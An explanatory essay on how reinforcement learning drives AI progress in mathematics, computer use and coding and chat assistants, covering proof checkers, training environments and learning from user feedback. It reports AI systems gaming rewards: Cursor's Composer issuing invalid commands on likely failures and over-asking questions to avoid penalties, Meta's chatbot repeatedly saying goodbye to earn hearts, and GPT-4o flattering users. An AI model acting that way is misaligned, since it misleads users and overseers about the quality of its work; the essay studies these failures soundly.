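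Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't require an expert, and a lucky guess at the final answer won't pass it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists proof checkers alongside answer checkers and software tests as sources of reward. With a proof checker, a developer can train a model on theorems that have no reference proof, provided that someone has stated them correctly.

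That condition matters because the kernel checks only the statement written in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of OpenAI's August results, stresses that a person still has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture named in the title. A mistranslation can yield a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The review also warns of shortcuts such as "sorry", a Lean keyword that lets an author leave part of a proof blank, but reports finding none in the ten main files.

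One of OpenAI's most famous claims shows why the translation between a written proof and Lean code needs checking. In September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

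In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics. Proving its existence is part of another prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had shown. His later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the published assessments as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims in prose. If he is right, the proof could be correct but establish less than OpenAI advertised.

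### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or helps them use the abilities they gained in pretraining more reliably. If it only brings out existing abilities, a company without outside data will stop making progress at a limit set by the pretraining text.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they came from. But as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the pretrained models overtook them on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the pretrained version of a fairly large model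 led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model more likely to use approaches that already worked often and less likely to use rare ones, so it may no longer solve problems that only a rare approach can solve.

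Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions in a set of school-level problems. The pretrained model had found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation improved results however many attempts the models had. A small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 always did better than its pretrained original, presumably because those solutions contained approaches that were new to the small model.

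These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and the mathematics models had trained mostly on school and competition problems. The researchers leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the results. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can make discoveries, since it found new strategies in games such as Go. They suggest that one cause of their results is that language offers too many possibilities for current methods to explore well.

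*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in direct reply that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretrained limit if the developer uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. When all the model's attempts at a hard problem fail, practice on easier problems can raise its success rate from practically zero to a level where some attempts succeed, and the model can then learn from the hard problem too.

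When a solution has many steps, the two positions are closer than they seem, because making a model more reliable at steps it can already do may let it solve problems it otherwise almost never would. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a pretrained model has an independent 10% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof once in ten billion attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will complete the proof about 35% of the time.

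The results of 2026 make the strictest version of the limit hard to defend. If a problem was really open, the model could not have memorised a proof of it. Someone could still argue that the pretrained model could already produce every step, but then pretraining supplies much of new mathematics, and the limit is very high. OpenAI has not released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't compare it with its pretrained version, as Yue and colleagues did with smaller models. The weakness they identified remains, however. In October 2026 *Self-Evolution Reasoner* still described the method's dependence on the model's own ability to explore as a fundamental limitation.

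### What a given gain costs

Reinforcement learning might also stall because it becomes too expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the cost in October 2025 from OpenAI's published charts. He compared using more computing power for reinforcement learning during training with using it for longer reasoning when the model answers a question.

On the AIME, about 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord extended the comparison to pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more computing. Other researchers estimate that one such step improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in reasoning. Since reinforcement learning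 needs twice as many powers of ten as reasoning for the same gain, matching the step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford such increases because they had spent almost nothing on reinforcement learning at first. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between two early OpenAI models raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but it would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

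The FrontierMath scores allow a rough test of Ord's rates. On the kind of S-shaped curve he assumes, the climb from 5% to 97.6% is about 2.4 times as long as the climb from 20% to 80%. If his rates held for this benchmark, going from 5% to 97.6% would have taken about four billion times as much reinforcement learning, or about 60,000 times as much reasoning per problem. No company could have increased its reinforcement learning by anything close to four billion times in 14 months.

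Most of the gain must therefore have come from other sources, such as better training methods, better practice problems, stronger pretrained models or longer reasoning. His estimate could still be correct for a developer who adds computing to an unchanged method, but it was a poor guide to how fast mathematical ability would improve, because the methods and models changed.

Ord also expected further gains to depend on longer reasoning, and the evidence better supports him here. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their ideas and about $15 million worth of computing. OpenAI denies the allegations.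 If the $15 million figure is roughly right, the hardest results still depend on large amounts of computing power.

### What people had already supplied

Mathematics is the best example of rapid progress without deployment data or physical experiments, but that progress still depended on what people had written. AlphaZero started from the rules of a game, whereas every language model described here started from a huge body of human writing, including textbooks, papers and worked solutions. DeepSeek's model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before its reinforcement learning began. Without that initial ability, most groups of attempts would have contained no correct answer to learn from.

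The problems also came from experts. Competition organisers had spent decades writing questions with definite answers at finely graded levels of difficulty, which this kind of training needs. Few other fields have anything similar. Developers may come to depend less on such collections as models begin to write their own problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect this has already happened, because some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts are so specific that they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of them.

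The field's greatest advantage is that a proof contains everything a checker needs to decide whether it is correct.

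## Computer use and office work: tasks that are hard to practise in a data centre

AI systems learned computer use (operating browsers, spreadsheets and other software) more slowly than they learned mathematics, even though many office tasks are easy to check. Anyone can see whether an online order contains the right item or whether a tax return was submitted.

Dwarkesh Patel's explanation, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), is that a task must also be replayable ("grindable", in his word), as coding tasks are. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same software project with the same missing feature, but it can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block the bots.

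Identical conditions matter because methods like DeepSeek's compare each attempt with others at the same task. On a live website, prices, stock and page layouts change, so one attempt might score better than another only because the site had changed.

Live services cause problems even for researchers who only want to test a model. Eight of the 369 computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark use Google Drive. According to the benchmark's project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, these tasks can fail to start because of network changes, and testers may leave them out.

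Patel mentions two other likely causes. Models see far less high-quality visual material than text in pretraining, and video fills the context window much faster than text does. He calls replayability an underrated cause, but it explains weak performance on websites better than on spreadsheets, because a developer can install a spreadsheet program on as many machines as it likes. If models are still poor at spreadsheets, the reason must be something else, such as a shortage of good practice tasks.

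### How to build a training environment

Developers can get around the problem by building copies of the websites. AI companies publish little about how they do this, but *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, describes the process for a public benchmark that has the same parts as a training environment.

The researchers first built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, which they could run themselves and reset to the same state each time. They filled these with the records of invented users, keeping names, dates and amounts consistent across the sites. Then they wrote tasks for AI agents (models that act by using software). In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, operating an old-fashioned claims portal, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank records.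 Partway through, a new email changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

The average task is scored on about 27 checkpoints. These all concern the final state of the computer, so an agent can reach it by any route. Programs do most of the checking, but a language model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context. Those judgements account for about 12% of the total score.

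The last job is to look for flaws. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. Researchers call this reward hacking. It does more damage in training than in a test, because reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat the successful trick. To catch such flaws, the team had two people complete each task from start to finish and studied how several leading models attempted it. The team also looked for scoring rules that reject good work. Similar flaws seem to occur in commercial training. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic refers to a passage in its guidelines for Claude that permits unintended strategies in "buggy training environments".

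All this takes a lot of skilled labour. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, after learning the software from tutorials and manuals. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. Tasks proposed by a language model were cheap, but they tended to include unrealistic files, combine unrelated operations and allow reward hacking.

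Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint on this work. His company's environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and he says the number of top specialists in such attacks is limited. He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre has an interest in presenting expertise as scarce, since his company sells it. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, credits better AI and better research with most of the improvement in environments.

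The trade in training environments has grown quickly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who is responsible for training environments at the data supplier Scale AI, says reinforcement learning makes up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures describe one supplier's mix of work, and the share could have risen partly because other work declined. An environment for banking websites has to cover almost every step a customer might take.

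Even with a perfect copy of a website, practice on long tasks is expensive. Snorkel AI, a data supplier that helped develop OSWorld 2.0, estimates on its *Computer Use* page that GPT-5.5 costs about $25.50 per task. At that price, the five million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in training would cost about $130 million. A developer pays less for computing than its customers do, but each attempt at an hours-long office task will still cost far more than one at a competition problem.

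### Short tasks and long ones

The original OSWorld tasks each take a person about two minutes. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, a saved copy of a computer in its starting state, and a script that inspects the final state. The agent sees the screen, moves the mouse and types, and it gets either full credit or none for the task.

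The website Future Humanism (2026) reports that people complete 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exceeded this score in March 2026 with 75%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses the official results, shows that by August the best agent had reached 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% without specialised additions.

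OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and the best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of them. The benchmark has two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them using sᵢ, the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task i, and N, the number of tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

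An agent that earned 80% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 80% and a full-completion score of zero. Full completion is also very demanding on long tasks. An agent with an independent 97.5% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would pass all of them only about half the time. For an expense claim, full completion is usually the more relevant measure, since a claim with the wrong amount is of little use.

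Later results are higher, but the conditions vary.

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Second entry in Snorkel AI's table | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only | not listed | 72.6% |

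Snorkel AI doesn't explain why Opus 5 has two such different scores at the same setting. One possible reason is that the benchmark's August release changed some tasks and the grading. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks the results, calls mixing the two releases "the main trap". OpenAI used a subset of 82 tasks, so its partial score can't be compared with the 54.8% from June.

Some of the apparent progress may come from these changes. On the August release, Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, completed 36.1% of the tasks, and Fable 5.1, which came out in September, completed 41.7%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. That rise is much smaller than the one from 20.6% to 44.3%. Developers may also have trained on the tasks, websites and records of agents' attempts that Yuan and colleagues published, or on close imitations.

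Office work that depends on judgement shows a similar mixture. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI now recommends a cheap model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports.

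Building a financial model is harder than finding figures in one. MBABench 2.0 has 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models, and the best system in Snorkel AI's October table passed 15.8% of them. Snorkel AI benefits if models appear to need more data, but the result fits with Tom Davidson using financial modelling as an example of missing coverage.

Agents now outscore people on short tasks, so Patel's description of progress as slow is out of date for those tasks. Agents are still weak on long tasks, though improving. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but the leading agents still failed more than half of a set of office tasks that a skilled person typically finishes in under two hours. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents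 also scored well below people on long tasks in a benchmark published in late November, which covers phones as well as computers.

The types of mistake help distinguish between Patel's explanations. Yuan and colleagues found that agents were good at individual actions but forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. Better vision alone would not fix these failures to keep track of a long task.

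Vision still matters, however. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 short tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and found that models still clicked in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld.

Replayable copies of websites would let a model practise dealing with interruptions and checking its work, so the recent gains are what Patel would predict. But better pretraining and longer context windows could also have produced them. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to train the same model with and without the copied websites and publish the results.

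### Whether practice carries over to other work

AI companies are betting that they can automate office work without building separate training environments for every job, which would take a very long time. As Patel describes the bet, a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The company can tolerate very inefficient training because it pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model then learns each new job in its context window. People often say that new employees need six months to become productive, and a large enough window might hold those six months of experience.

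*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is a controlled study of one small part of this question. The researchers kept the training recipe fixed and varied the prompts and the type of reward separately. The prompts were either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking answers or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The models were small, with about 3 to 8 billion weights.

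Practice on chat requests scored by a reward model improved models' mathematics nearly as much as practice on mathematics problems with checked answers did. Practice on mathematics carried over less to open-ended tasks, where improvement depended more on what a model had practised and how the researchers rewarded it. This counts somewhat against the companies' bet that checkable tasks can teach skills that nobody can easily check.

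Even the successful transfer may not be the kind companies need. A model can hardly learn new mathematics from chat requests, so the training probably drew out ability it already had from pretraining. Yue and colleagues suspected the same of reinforcement learning in general. The models also gave single answers, without the step-by-step reasoning that leading systems use, and had no software to operate. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent that has practised expense claims can manage a visa application.

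People in the industry say that training on one task only partly carries over to others. Rane told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that it has "fundamental limitations". He also sees AI companies' models diverging as each company chooses which activities to train for. This is consistent with Snorkel AI's October tables, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on legal work, Meta's Muse Wonder on manufacturing decisions and xAI's Grok 4.7 on insurance underwriting. If environments taught a single general skill, one might expect the same model to lead everywhere, although some of the margins are tiny. Rane, like McIntyre, works for a company that would sell less if a few environments were enough.

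Anthropic has made the boldest claim on the other side. In a November announcement quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it said that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Carry-over from software to robots would be impressive, but a model with no training on a particular task may still have practised many similar ones, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data to check.

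Dario Amodei told Patel that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then has it work with long ones. Patel takes this as a warning, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He asks how a model that can't extend its skills from short tasks to long ones could go from office exercises to running a company. On the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, full completion fell almost to zero, though agents still earned a good deal of partial credit.

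Models could ease the problem by building the environments themselves. Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once models can copy applications faithfully, and rebuilding a complex application would also be good coding practice. The sceptics in Transformer's account consider this circular, because a model can't create realistic data about a messy workplace until it understands such workplaces, and it can't understand them without the data. The poor task proposals that Yuan and colleagues got from a language model partly support the sceptics. A coding model can compare its copy of an email program with the original, but it has no similar way to check whether the invented company using the program behaves like a real one.

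### Tasks that nobody can reset

Some work cannot be copied for an AI to practise on, however good the software becomes. Patel's examples include winning an election or a court case, trading profitably and building a business. He imagines placing a heavily trained AI system in Texas politics in 1948, where it has to advise Lyndon Johnson on winning his Senate seat better than Johnson could advise himself. In another example, the system receives $100 million in 2002 and has to build SpaceX.

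The result of such work can take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed. If a campaign makes a thousand decisions and wins, the win doesn't show which of them helped, which hurt and which made no difference. AlphaZero could separate good moves from bad ones because it played an enormous number of games under the same rules. A campaign can't be repeated that way, because the next election has different candidates and voters remember the last one.

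Partial substitutes exist, but they leave out the reactions of real people. For instance, a developer can replay old market prices, but those prices don't respond to the model's trades. A developer can also simulate voters, but the model then learns what persuades the simulated voters, even where they differ from real ones.

Human politicians and founders can't rerun events either, and they get far fewer attempts than any AI system in training. Patel concludes that AI systems will need to learn as people do, from small amounts of ambiguous experience, the ability Davidson expects automated researchers to discover. Patel leaves open whether spending a trillion dollars instead of billions on environments would produce something equivalent within the context window. He thinks the most valuable information appears only when people use a model for real work. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's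 computing power already goes to serving users, and he considers it a waste that this work does so little to improve the model.

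## Coding and chat assistants: training on what users do

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains two of its models on the reactions of the programmers who use them. This is an exception to Patel's complaint that a model learns almost nothing from serving customers. Cursor has published accounts of both models, and all the figures in those accounts are the company's own.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

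Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer has a chance p of accepting a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

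0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by making suggestions only when their chance of success is at least that high. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Training follows a standard rule for improving the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

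Here π is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. The rule makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. It is exact only if the actions come from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh user reactions. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

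The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jain doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two models. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions, and programmers accepted 250 and rejected 750. (This 25% acceptance rate is invented, because Cursor doesn't publish the real one.) With the new model, they would see 790 suggestions, accept about 253 and reject 537. The new model is a better product because it interrupts programmers much less often. But it seems to have learned mainly when to make no suggestion, and the figures are weak evidence that it writes better code.

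### Training an agent on live sessions

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing code. Like other coding models, it learned mostly in simulated training environments. These can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but simulating the programmer is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor added training on live sessions to avoid this problem.

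In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error, starting rates or how many rounds of training produced the gains. The biggest improvement was in speed, which is useful but isn't itself a gain in capability.

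Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been throwing out sessions in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those sessions as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, the number of edits would have collapsed.

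Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but easier to detect, because real users want their work done and will notice when it isn't. Their second example only partly supports this, because Cursor noticed the agent's excessive questions by monitoring how often it made edits, and the reward that was supposed to reflect what users wanted had been encouraging those questions.

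### Learning from corrections

A rejection shows that a suggestion was wrong but not what the correct code would have been. The programmer usually goes on to write that code, and Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used it to train a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud, a Chinese computing provider.

Their system records the code just before and just after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. It then tracks the code between those two pieces until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, and treats whatever is there at that point as the correct answer. A larger language model trims this answer to the length of a single suggestion, further checks remove unsuitable examples, and the completion model is trained to produce the result. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

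This gain is larger than the one Cursor reported for Composer, and the method is easier to defend. Dong and colleagues argue that programmers are accountable for the final code, so the code they keep reflects a serious judgement about what works. However, part of the gain could come from the trimming step, which aims for suggestions that a person can check in seconds. People may accept short suggestions more readily whether or not the model has become better at programming.

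### When approval becomes the target

Chat users have much less at stake when they react to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested training on such reactions. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used it alongside two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to train three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the hearts had. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

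| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who weren't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts had a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

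Hearts are also rare. Users gave them to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The reward model predicted them well, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But hearts measure something other than helpfulness, so predicting them more accurately wouldn't have solved the problem.

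OpenAI ran into a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

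The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. An A/B test of this kind offers little protection against flattery, because it measures users' approval, which the model had been trained in part to win. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

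User approval is a noisy measure of quality. Very few users react, and those who do aren't typical. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell whether the reply is correct, though they can tell whether it is friendly. Users also react within seconds, while bad advice may take months to cause harm. Code is different because a programmer can run it, and the person who accepts a mistake tends to have to deal with it later.

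### What users write back

Users also reveal a lot in their next message, when they point out a mistake or repeat an instruction the model ignored. Academic researchers have studied these follow-up messages more than live training, because they can get collections of old conversations but seldom have a product with millions of users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on such messages without asking anyone to label them. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no", the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original reply. The training signal for token i is

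Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

where x is the conversation before the reply, yᵢ is the token, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the reply up to that point, and o is the user's next message. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes the word less likely in that position. The model thus learns to give straight away the answer it would otherwise have given only after a complaint.

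Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. One, an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. A smaller Qwen3 gained 8.2 points on a test scored by a judge's preferences but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. Most of the other changes were small. The users had been talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Feedback on their own mistakes might help more.

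*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such disappointing results are partly due to the usual way of measuring improvement. The paper tested how well models revised faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A much smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%.

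They then used a strong language model to judge which revision was better in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. Researchers often use language models as judges, so they may be overlooking real improvements. A model that can't find a mistake by itself also tends to be worse at recognising the correction, so user feedback would be most useful where automatic judges are least reliable.

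The results on real conversations need some caution because a language model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on these examples it agreed with a human checker only a little more than chance. Agreement was much better on examples where the researchers had planted the errors, and there feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. The experiment also tested whether feedback improves a single answer, which is easier than using it to improve a model's later answers to other people.

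None of these academic studies trained a model that was serving users at the time. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which presents another method for learning from conversations, predicts that training a model while it serves users would bring "major gains" over training on fixed data. The paper does not test that prediction, and the gains Cursor reported for Composer were modest.

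### What maintainers notice and tests miss

Even so, people who use or maintain software see faults that automatic tests miss. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A program marks each AI-written solution, or patch, by running tests on it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects whether they would accept the patches into their software.

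The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the problems. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these, which gives an idea of how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

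After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than by the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The study also suggests that developers were already making progress on these problems, since Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

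Tests may also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI has pointed out, the tests in such benchmarks come from particular human-written changes. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in one.

The maintainers' comments cover qualities that nobody had written a test for, which is the kind of feedback a company would hope to get from deployment. But METR got them by paying four people by the hour, so a company can buy some of this expert judgement without having millions of customers.

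### Learning after release

Some researchers expect learning from experience to do much more than fine-tune products. In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that human-written data is running out in important fields and that systems can learn little from it that people don't already know. A system that learns from its own actions produces new data as it improves, because it reaches new situations. They wanted rewards to come from the consequences of those actions in the world instead of a person's opinion of them. By that standard, code that still works a month later is a better signal than a heart on a chat reply. Dong and colleagues present their system as a step towards this kind of learning.

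Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes the idea furthest in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He points out that people learn separately but copies of an AI system could pool what they learn, so a single model would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks this "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" could produce a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms. He describes the idea more fully in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Following a suggestion by Beren Millidge, Patel imagines specialised agents that do different jobs and send what they learn to a central model, which trains on it in batches.

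Patel's argument depends on continual learning, and the main technical obstacle is that new learning overwrites old. The same weights in a network contribute to many skills, so changing them to improve one skill can damage others. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence it gets worse in larger language models. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, but this works better for small adjustments than for large new skills.

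Others think that models can do without continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI predicts that larger versions of current systems will become indistinguishable from human learners. Current systems already make up for their fixed weights with long context windows, written notes and searchable records of past sessions.

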